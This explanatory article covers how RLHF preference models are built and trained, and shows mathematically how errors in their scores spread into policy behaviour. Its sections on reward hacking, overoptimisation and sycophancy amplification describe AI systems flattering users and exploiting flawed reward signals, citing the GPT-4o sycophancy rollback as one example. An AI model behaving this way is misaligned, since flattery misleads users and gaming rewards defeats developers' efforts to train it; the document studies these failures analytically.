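# Models of human preference and how their errors spread into the AI systems trained on them

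## How a preference model differs from a base model

A preference model is a neural network that estimates how much people would like a language model's answer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Most papers call it a reward model. Developers fit it to records of people's choices between answers, then use its scores to train or filter the language model that the public will use. They use a model for this because people read too slowly to score every answer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at the AI company Anthropic on about 506,000 prompts, and every answer it produced during training needed a score.

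The designers care about the true reward, which is how good an answer is by their own standard. Nobody observes it directly. People's choices are evidence about it, and a preference model is a statistical fit to that evidence. Its scores can be wrong because the raters chose badly or because the fit is poor, and in both cases a language model trained on the scores learns the mistake.

### From next-token prediction to a score

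A base model is a network trained only to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. For a text $s_1, \dots, s_k$ the base model gives each token a probability in the light of the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole text is the product

$$p(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

Training raises the probability that a base model assigns to the texts in its corpus. If the text so far is a question, the model gives high probability to whatever usually follows such a question on the web, which may be a good answer, a bad one or another question.

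Developers usually tune a base model on example answers before they optimise it against a preference model. For the tuning, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labelers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The tuned model is called the starting policy. A policy is the model that writes the answers, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

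Developers make the preference model by copying the starting policy, or sometimes the base model itself, and changing its last layer. In a language model, that layer converts an internal summary of the text, which is a long list of numbers, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The list has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). The much simpler replacement layer multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the products to get the score $r(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The new weights start out random, and training adjusts them along with the old layers. The preference model can still use what the network had learned about language and the world, and it also keeps some of the base model's values.

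The two networks need not be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used a preference model with 6 billion parameters to score the answers of policies with up to 175 billion. They chose the smaller size because it saved computation and because training a preference model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

The new layer learns from comparison data, which records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. Raters for Bai and colleagues chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and picked one. Raters for Ouyang and colleagues ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each task yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from one task overlap heavily, and when Ouyang's team shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, the preference model overfitted within a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step fixed the problem.

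### The Bradley–Terry model

Raters supply choices and the network supplies scores, so training needs a rule that links them. The usual one dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the chance that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ the logistic function of the score difference:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}.$$

Suppose $a$ scores 1.2 and $b$ scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, which means about 73 people in 100 are predicted to pick $a$. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that 88% would pick the higher-scoring option if the difference is 2, and 95% if it is 3. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that Elo ratings in chess have the same structure. In the conversion that Bai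 and colleagues use, a one-point difference in score equals about 174 Elo points.

The loss for a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\,\text{rejected}))}}.$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked $a$ and 1.31 if the rater picked $b$. Training on each comparison raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite choice. That probability is 0.27 when a rater picks $a$ and 0.73 when a rater picks $b$. Over many raters, these changes cancel out when the predicted share matches the real one, so if 73% of people choose $a$, the loss is lowest at a score difference of about 1. This gives the size of a score difference a meaning. A preference model is miscalibrated when its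 score differences are too large or too small for how often, or how strongly, people prefer one answer.

The formula also implies that raters almost never pick the worse answer when the gap in scores is wide. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice is. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random.

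Only differences enter the loss, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Take any number $c(x)$ and add it to the score of every answer to prompt $x$. It cancels:

$$\big(r(x,a) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,b) + c(x)\big) = r(x,a) - r(x,b).$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of two responses to a prompt does not change how well they fit the data. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 fit as well as 1.2 and 0.2, and the constant can be different for every prompt. So a poem that scores 1.2 is not necessarily better than an answer to a tax question that scores 0.2, because no rater compared the two. Researchers do normalise the scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. But a single shift for the whole dataset sets only the overall level and leaves the offsets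 that training happened to produce between prompts unchanged.

### What developers do with the scores

The commonest use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Since the policy could drift towards strange text that happens to score well, developers usually subtract a penalty for distance from the starting policy $\pi_0$. For each prompt they look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

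$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second quantity is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the old policy chose each of two answers half the time and the new one picks the first 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$ nats. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and large when the new policy often gives answers that the old one almost never gave.

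The constant $\beta$, which some papers write as $\lambda$ or $\tau$, sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep the answers close to those the preference model saw in training, where that model's scores are somewhat reliable. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit overoptimisation, where the preference model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. The penalty can be tiny in practice. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points of score, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

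In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws $n$ answers from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Bai and colleagues, who call this rejection sampling, mostly drew 16. The chance of returning any particular answer is at most $n$ times its chance in a single draw, so the results cannot move far from the starting policy. The KL divergence is at most $\ln n$, or 2.8 nats for 16 draws.

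Developers can also use the scores to filter data. They score a stock of answers, keep the good ones and train on those in the ordinary way. If they apply one cutoff to all prompts, the filter may discard every answer to one question and keep every answer to another merely because the arbitrary constant in the scores differs between prompts. The constant does no harm in best-of-n, where it adds the same amount to all $n$ candidates, or in the reinforcement learning objective, where it adds an amount that no policy can influence.

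Developers can use a preference model's scores to train a starting policy or to filter its outputs. In either case, the resulting policy is a combined system. Other methods train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate preference model.

### Data, errors and who notices them

A preference model is trained on far less data than a base model. DeepSeek's researchers trained the larger base model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens, while Bai and colleagues had about 162,000 comparisons and Stiennon and colleagues had 64,832. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per comparison, the larger of these two sets is about 1/200,000 the size of the DeepSeek corpus. A preference model can work with so little data because it starts as a copy of a network already trained on a large corpus. It has to learn from the comparisons which of the many things it can detect in an answer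 should raise or lower the score, and many different rules can fit a set that small.

A base model makes an error when it assigns a low probability to the token that actually came next, so the corpus itself contains the correct answer. This standard ignores how much an error matters, and Stiennon and colleagues observed that it doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. Preference models were meant to fix this, but they are judged against human choices, and people differ. Labelers working for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

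Disagreement among raters limits how accurate any preference model can be. If two raters drawn independently from the same pool agree on 72.6% of pairs, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single rater at most about 84% of the time. The preference models that Ouyang and colleagues tested were 72.4% accurate for raters whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% accurate for held-out raters. Part of the shortfall from 100% comes from disagreement that no model could remove, and the rest is model error.

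A preference model can predict the raters perfectly and still be wrong about the true reward. Anthropic instructed its crowdworkers to reward only honest answers, yet they often preferred replies with broken web links. A model that scores such replies highly is correct as measured by its loss, but it has a bias, meaning a systematic error that gives extra score to answers with some feature.

In one pair from a test set by Bai and colleagues, preference models strongly favoured a fluent but false answer over an admission of ignorance. The question was how American presidential elections work. The false answer put the total number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250, where the real figures are 538 and 270. The other answer suggested a web search. The researchers caught the failure because they had written the pair themselves and knew which answer was false. They also noted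 that human-written text was outside the models' training distribution, which may explain part of the failure.

A base model's errors are visible because developers can measure its loss on fresh text and anyone can read what it writes. A preference model's scores go to a training algorithm rather than the public, so the first sign of a fault is often odd behaviour in the AI system trained on them, weeks or months later. The best-known case involves sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user when accuracy or good judgment calls for something else. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to its model GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI explained in a statement, reproduced in Futurism's *Flattening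 Flattery*, that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the company's primary reward signal. Offline tests missed the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but good ratings in trials with users persuaded the company to go ahead. Users complained after the release.

A stranger and longer-lasting fault began with GPT-5.1, when OpenAI's models started to mention goblins and gremlins. The company traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and that the habit spread to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*,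 the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training when the company found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed the goblins at once. Neither case is a clean example of a faulty Bradley–Terry model, because the thumbs ratings in the earlier case judged single answers and OpenAI describes the source of the goblins only as a reward signal. But in both cases the scores shaped the policy's behaviour in the same way as a Bradley–Terry model's would, and people found the error by reading the policy's output.

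### History and current use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began outside language. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, and used it to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT. Raters preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A month later Bai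 and colleagues, who call the reward model a "preference model", trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together and updated both the preference model and the policy roughly every week with new comparisons.

Since then, other methods have replaced preference models for some tasks. In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's developers used such rule-based checks wherever they could because these are hard to exploit. For tasks with no checkable answer, a language model can act as an AI judge and grade the answer, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats human feedback, checkable rewards and rubrics as parallel branches of the same training method.

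Laboratories often combine rules, AI judges and preference models in one system. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists rules for matters such as format, an AI judge with a reference answer for tasks that have one, and a preference model trained on human choices for open-ended requests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar division, but another language model, DeepSeek-V3, made the choices in the 66,000 pairs used to train the helpfulness model, where earlier projects had used human raters. The separate safety model learned from answers labelled safe or unsafe one at a time, so it does not use the Bradley–Terry formula.

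NVIDIA's recent systems use a newer form of preference model called a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment before it gives scores. The version in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. It still learns from human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) argues, citing several earlier studies, that generative reward models generalise better than traditional Bradley–Terry models and are harder for policies to exploit.

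DeepSeek went further and gave up scalar preference models altogether for its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the policy now uses rubrics to grade answers to hard-to-check tasks, though the company still uses a small set of human annotations. Other developers have kept scalar preference models. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (September 2026) includes a stage of reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a preference model that anyone can download, on prompts from the dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. When the developers tested that model on public comparisons with very long answers, it gave high positive scores to both the preferred and the rejected answers, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not rule out.

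By late 2026, developers were using different rewards for conversation and for task work within a single model family. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained a "teacher" for conversation mainly by RLHF, with a generative reward model and newly collected preference data. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), published a month later, describes further training of one of those models on software, tool-use and document tasks. The researchers used automatic checks and rubrics for the rewards and dropped the KL penalty.

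## How an error in the scores becomes an error in behaviour

Optimising a policy against a preference model with a KL penalty has an exact solution, a short formula that gives the best policy for any set of scores. If developers could set the probability of every possible answer by hand, they could use the formula to produce that policy and calculate the effect of any wrong score. Real training only approximates this ideal policy, but the formula is still the clearest guide to which errors do damage.

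### The ideal optimised policy

The objective is the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. Suppose some policy $\pi$ already maximises it for a prompt $x$. Then moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so an extra bit of probability must be worth the same wherever it goes. Its worth is the answer's score minus a charge that grows as the answer becomes more probable than it was at the start:

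$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \text{the same constant for every answer } y.$$

Solving for $\pi$, and requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, gives

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalised text generation, derives the formula this way. The formula is much older than language models. According to Dymetman's *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

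The factor $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the answer's probability before optimisation. An answer that the starting policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its score, and two answers with equal scores keep the same ratio of probabilities. The factor $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ increases with the score, multiplying an answer's weight by $e$ for every $\beta$ points. A 2-point lead therefore multiplies an answer's weight relative to another's by about 7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 3,000 at $\beta = 0.25$. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The divisor $Z(x)$ is the sum of all the weights, and it cancels the arbitrary constant in the scores.

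To show that no other policy does as well, a proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The policy appears only in the last term, which is zero when $\pi = \pi_\beta$ and lowers the total otherwise. So a trained policy falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence to the ideal policy $\pi_\beta$. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses this result to choose which comparisons to collect.

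### Errors in the log-odds

All answers to a prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it drops out of the ratio between any two of them:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\beta(a \mid x)}{\pi_\beta(b \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}.$$

Now write each score as the true reward plus an error, with both in the same units. If the errors are $e(a)$ and $e(b)$, the log-odds between the two answers are off by

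$$\frac{e(a) - e(b)}{\beta}.$$

An error has no effect if it changes both answers' scores by the same amount. Any other error has a larger effect as $\beta$ shrinks, so stronger optimisation magnifies the preference model's errors by the same factor as its correct judgements.

Suppose a user asks about something they have got wrong. The starting policy gives a correct answer with probability 0.8 and a flattering one with probability 0.2. The correct answer has a true reward of 1, and the flattering one has a true reward of 0. The table shows how often the ideal policy gives the flattering answer, depending on how much the preference model overrates it.

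| Overrated by | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 65% | 97% |

With an error of 0.5, the correct answer still scores higher, 1 against 0.5, and the flattering answer's share falls, as it should, from 20% to 13% and then to 3%, but more slowly than it would with accurate scores. With only two answers, the developer could fully compensate by halving $\beta$, because the error only halves the gap between their scores.

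An error of 1.5 gives the flattering answer the highest score, so every increase in optimisation makes the system worse. The share of flattering answers rises to 29% at $\beta = 1$ and 65% at $\beta = 0.25$. Over the same range, the average score rises from 1.10 to 1.15 and then 1.32, while the average true reward falls from 0.80 to 0.71 and then 0.35, so overoptimisation starts with the first step. This takes only a small change in the system, with a KL divergence of 0.47 nats at $\beta = 0.25$.

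The log-odds error can be large even when it is harmless. At $\beta = 0.25$, overrating the flattering answer by 0.5 inflates its odds more than sevenfold compared with accurate scores. This matters little because training makes that answer rarer anyway. The error matters when it exceeds the true gap between the answers, here 1 point. Answers of nearly equal quality are therefore the easiest to put in the wrong order, though a mistake between them also does the least harm.

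### From single answers to behaviours

A real prompt has more possible answers than anyone could list, and developers mostly care about behaviours that many answers share, such as flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend the analysis to these. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, so that the average of $g$ is the behaviour's share. In the notation used here (their $\beta$ is the inverse), the change in that share is

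$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

The proof starts from the average of $g$ under the ideal policy, which is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z(x)$, where $Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Subtracting the average under the starting policy, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]$, gives $\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{r/\beta}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]\right)/Z(x)$. The numerator is the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ under the starting policy. Since $Z(x)$ is positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ under that policy.

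A behaviour can become more common in training just because it correlates with high scores. For example, a preference model might give no credit for flattery and still make it more common, if the starting policy's flattering answers also tend to be better organised and the preference model scores organisation highly. The correlation has to hold among answers to the same prompt. If one kind of question tends to get both flattering answers and high scores, that alone does not make flattery more common, because the policy does not choose the questions.

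For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the identity becomes

$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)},$$

where $p$ is the share under the starting policy, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with the behaviour, and $m_0$ is the average over the rest. In the two-answer example with an error of 1.5 and $\beta = 1$, this is $0.16 \times (4.48 - 2.72)/3.07 \approx 0.09$, which takes the share from 20% to 29%. Since $m_1$ and $m_0$ are averages of exponentials, a few rare answers with very high scores can decide the sign when $\beta$ is small.

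When optimisation is weak, meaning that $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of the scores, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$ and the identity reduces to

$$\text{change in share} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, r)}{\beta} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)}{\beta}.$$

$\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the plain average scores of answers with and without the behaviour. A developer can estimate all of this before any training, by sampling answers from the starting policy and scoring them. Shapira and colleagues did a version of this for sycophancy, and the sign of the gap predicted whether best-of-n selection would make sycophancy more or less common. The approximation predicts the size of the change less reliably than its direction. In the example, it predicts a rise of 8 percentage points at $\beta = 1$, where the exact figure is 9, and 32 points at $\beta = 0.25$, where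 it is 45.

The same logic applies to single steps of real training, at least when the reward is only right or wrong. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares their rewards. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that a GRPO training step makes a feature more common if it is more frequent among the group's successful answers than among its failures. Fine-tuning on filtered answers discards the failures, so it can't make this comparison and copies everything in the answers it keeps. In the paper's experiments, this kind of fine-tuning accumulated invalid steps that just happened to appear in successful answers, while GRPO kept such steps rare.

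The factor $p(1-p)$ explains why the frequency of a behaviour barely changes at first if the starting policy almost never or almost always shows it. The factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001 or 0.999. Reweighting has few answers with the behaviour to promote when $p$ is near 0, and few answers without it to promote or take probability from when $p$ is near 1.

Strong optimisation can make a behaviour common even if the starting policy rarely shows it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting policy that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, is effectively safe from amplification, which is right for weak optimisation but too reassuring for strong optimisation. Suppose a behaviour appears in 0.1% of the starting policy's answers, and every answer showing it scores 0.5 points more than every answer that doesn't. Its share is still only 0.2%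 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.7% at $\beta = 0.25$, so a developer who checked only these early stages would see nothing wrong. The share then reaches 13% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.05$.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling reweights answers by rank instead of by score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw from the starting policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. All $n$ draws score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$, and all score lower with probability $F^-(y)^n$. If no two different answers have the same score, best-of-n therefore returns $y$ with probability

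$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

In the two-answer example with an error of 1.5, a best-of-n system picks the flattering answer unless all $n$ draws are correct. The probability that it picks the flattering answer is therefore $1 - 0.8^n$, or 59% for $n = 4$ and 97% for $n = 16$. With an error of 0.5, it picks the flattering answer only if every draw is flattering, which happens 0.16% of the time for $n = 4$. Accurate scores would give the same 0.16%, because an error that leaves the order intact doesn't change which answer the system picks. But an error of 1.01 does as much harm as one of 1.5, because both reverse the order.

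Shapira and colleagues prove a matching covariance identity, which applies when ties and repeated answers are too rare to matter, as they usually are with long answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(n)}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(g,\, F^{\,n-1}\big).$$

An answer $y$ is selected if the other $n-1$ draws all score lower. This has probability $F(y)^{n-1}$, where $F(y)$ is the chance that a single draw scores lower than $y$. Since $y$ could have been any of the $n$ draws, its probability changes by a factor of $nF(y)^{n-1}$. For $n = 16$, an answer at the 99th percentile of scores becomes about 14 times as likely, and one at the median about 2,000 times less likely. A behaviour spreads if it is common near the top of the ranking, however far apart the scores are.

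The usual figure for how far best-of-n moves the policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.84 nats for $n = 16$. Researchers had long treated this as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The true value falls below it by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the starting policy's most likely answer, so for long free-form answers the formula is nearly exact. With short answers it can be far off. In the two-answer example with an error of 1.5, the true divergence for $n = 16$ is 1.44 nats, and no number of draws can push it beyond $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, while the formula grows without limit.

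The divergence under best-of-n grows slowly, though, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws. Reinforcement learning can go much further. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares best-of-n with the ideal policy without training anything. The researchers drew 8,192 answers per prompt from the starting policy, reweighted them by the exponential formula, and measured the result with a "gold" reward that stood in for the true one. Under both methods, the gold reward grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the preference model. The test covers only moderate optimisation, because reweighting 8,192 answers cannot produce a divergence above 9 nats.

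### Where real training departs from the formula

Most training runs end well before the model reaches the ideal policy. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value that Bai and colleagues used, a lead of 0.01 points multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000, so the ideal policy would give almost nothing but the top-scoring answers to each prompt. Training almost certainly ends long before that. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that some developers now drop the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Without the penalty, the ideal policy gives only the highest-scoring answers, and the actual result depends on how developers train the model and when they stop.

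How fast training changes the policy depends on the spread of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that reward rises very slowly if the preference model barely separates the answers that the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given gain rises tenfold when the variance of the scores falls a thousandfold. This limits the damage from small errors, since training may end before it has spread a behaviour that scores slightly too high or removed one that scores slightly too low.

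The path a policy takes during training matters, as well as how far it ends up from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that periodically resets the reference policy in the KL penalty to the current policy. Resets worked better than lowering $\beta$, although in theory the two should work equally well, because each round applies the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ again and the ideal policy after $i$ rounds is the one for a penalty of $\beta/i$. On a summarisation task, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with an ordinary penalty, and no choice of $\beta$ closed the gap. The researchers attribute this to the long training between resets, which they say settles the policy in regions where the preference model is more accurate. Resets made no real difference for one of the four models they tried.

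The $\beta$ set in a training recipe does not always have the effect it has in the formula. Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible answers, so training programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that several common ways of coding the estimate give biased gradients. In one of them, the expected gradient of the penalty is zero, so on average the penalty doesn't hold the policy back, whatever the value of $\beta$. The version that GRPO popularised is biased too, though training with it was stable. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did better with the unbiased version, both on the mathematics they were trained for and on other subjects. These experiments used checkable answers, but the same code could be used with a preference model's scores.

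The formula also treats every prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change that raises the score on one will alter its answers to others. Shapira and colleagues list limited model capacity among the reasons why a deployed system may not follow their predictions. The spread of OpenAI's goblins beyond the "Nerdy" personality is a likely example, because the formula gives no reason to expect it.

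Finally, training can find answers that the starting policy would practically never have produced. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so the formula covers these answers in principle, but a sample from the starting policy will not contain them. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved 23.5% of them on a single random try and all 29 within 64 tries, so training had mostly made existing solutions more likely.

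Abdulsalam and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. They built a test in which a small network rewrites strings of symbols, and the harder problems are too long to solve step by step within the length limit. Before reinforcement learning, the network had 1,024 tries at each of 80 problems and solved 17.5% of them, with none in the two hardest groups. After training, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries, because it had learned to merge several steps into one valid shortcut. A 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits showed a similar result.

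Both studies rewarded correct final answers, so the behaviour that emerged in training was useful. A policy trained on a preference model's scores can presumably shift in the same way towards answers that the preference model overrates. A covariance estimated from the starting policy's samples would not reveal those answers, and the comparison data are unlikely to include anything similar.

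## Miscalibrated scores

The ideal policy turns every score difference into a ratio of probabilities, so the size of a difference matters as well as its sign. Papers use "miscalibrated" for several faults. The probabilities implied by the scores may not match how often people choose an answer. The scores may be in the right order but too spread out or too bunched together. Or the preference model may reward answers for sounding confident, so the policy learns to state high confidence whether or not it is correct.

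### Predicted and actual choices

Researchers check the probabilities by drawing a calibration curve. They take comparisons held out from the preference model's training, convert each score difference into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and sort the comparisons into bins by that probability. For each bin, they plot how often raters chose the answer with the higher score against the average prediction. If the predictions in one bin average 75% but raters chose that answer only 68% of the time, the point falls below the diagonal and the model is overconfident about those comparisons.

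It is arbitrary which answer in a pair comes first. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of preference models that estimate their own uncertainty, therefore counts each pair twice, once in each order, which makes the curve symmetric about its centre. An overconfident model then has a curve that is too flat, and an underconfident one has an S-shaped curve. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between curve and diagonal, weighted by the number of pairs $n_m$ in each bin:

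$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share chosen}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\,\big|.$$

A low calibration error does not make a preference model useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned measures of this error fall to zero for a predictor that always returns the average. A preference model that gives every answer the same score does the equivalent. It predicts 50% for every pair, which is exactly the average outcome when each pair is counted in both orders. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, would be 0.25 for this model, compared with about 0.11 for a calibrated model whose predictions are all 88% or 12%.

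Bai and colleagues plotted their preference models' accuracy against the difference between two answers' scores. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The researchers concluded that developers could trust the scores to predict human choices, at least for answers like those in the training data and within the range of scores tested. They found serious failures once reinforcement learning pushed scores much higher. They also left out every comparison in which the rater had marked the weakest preference, so the result does not cover near-ties. A model calibrated on the remaining pairs presumably overestimates how much people agree on close ones.

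Recent estimates of miscalibration vary widely, partly because studies measure different things. *RewardUQ* found errors mostly below 0.10 on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs, for models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It had first excluded training settings that produced an error above 0.05 on validation data, so an ordinary preference model may do worse. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports errors on RewardBench of 26.7% for a baseline model and 5.2% for its best version, but it compared predictions with quality tiers (bad, normal and good) instead of pairwise choices.

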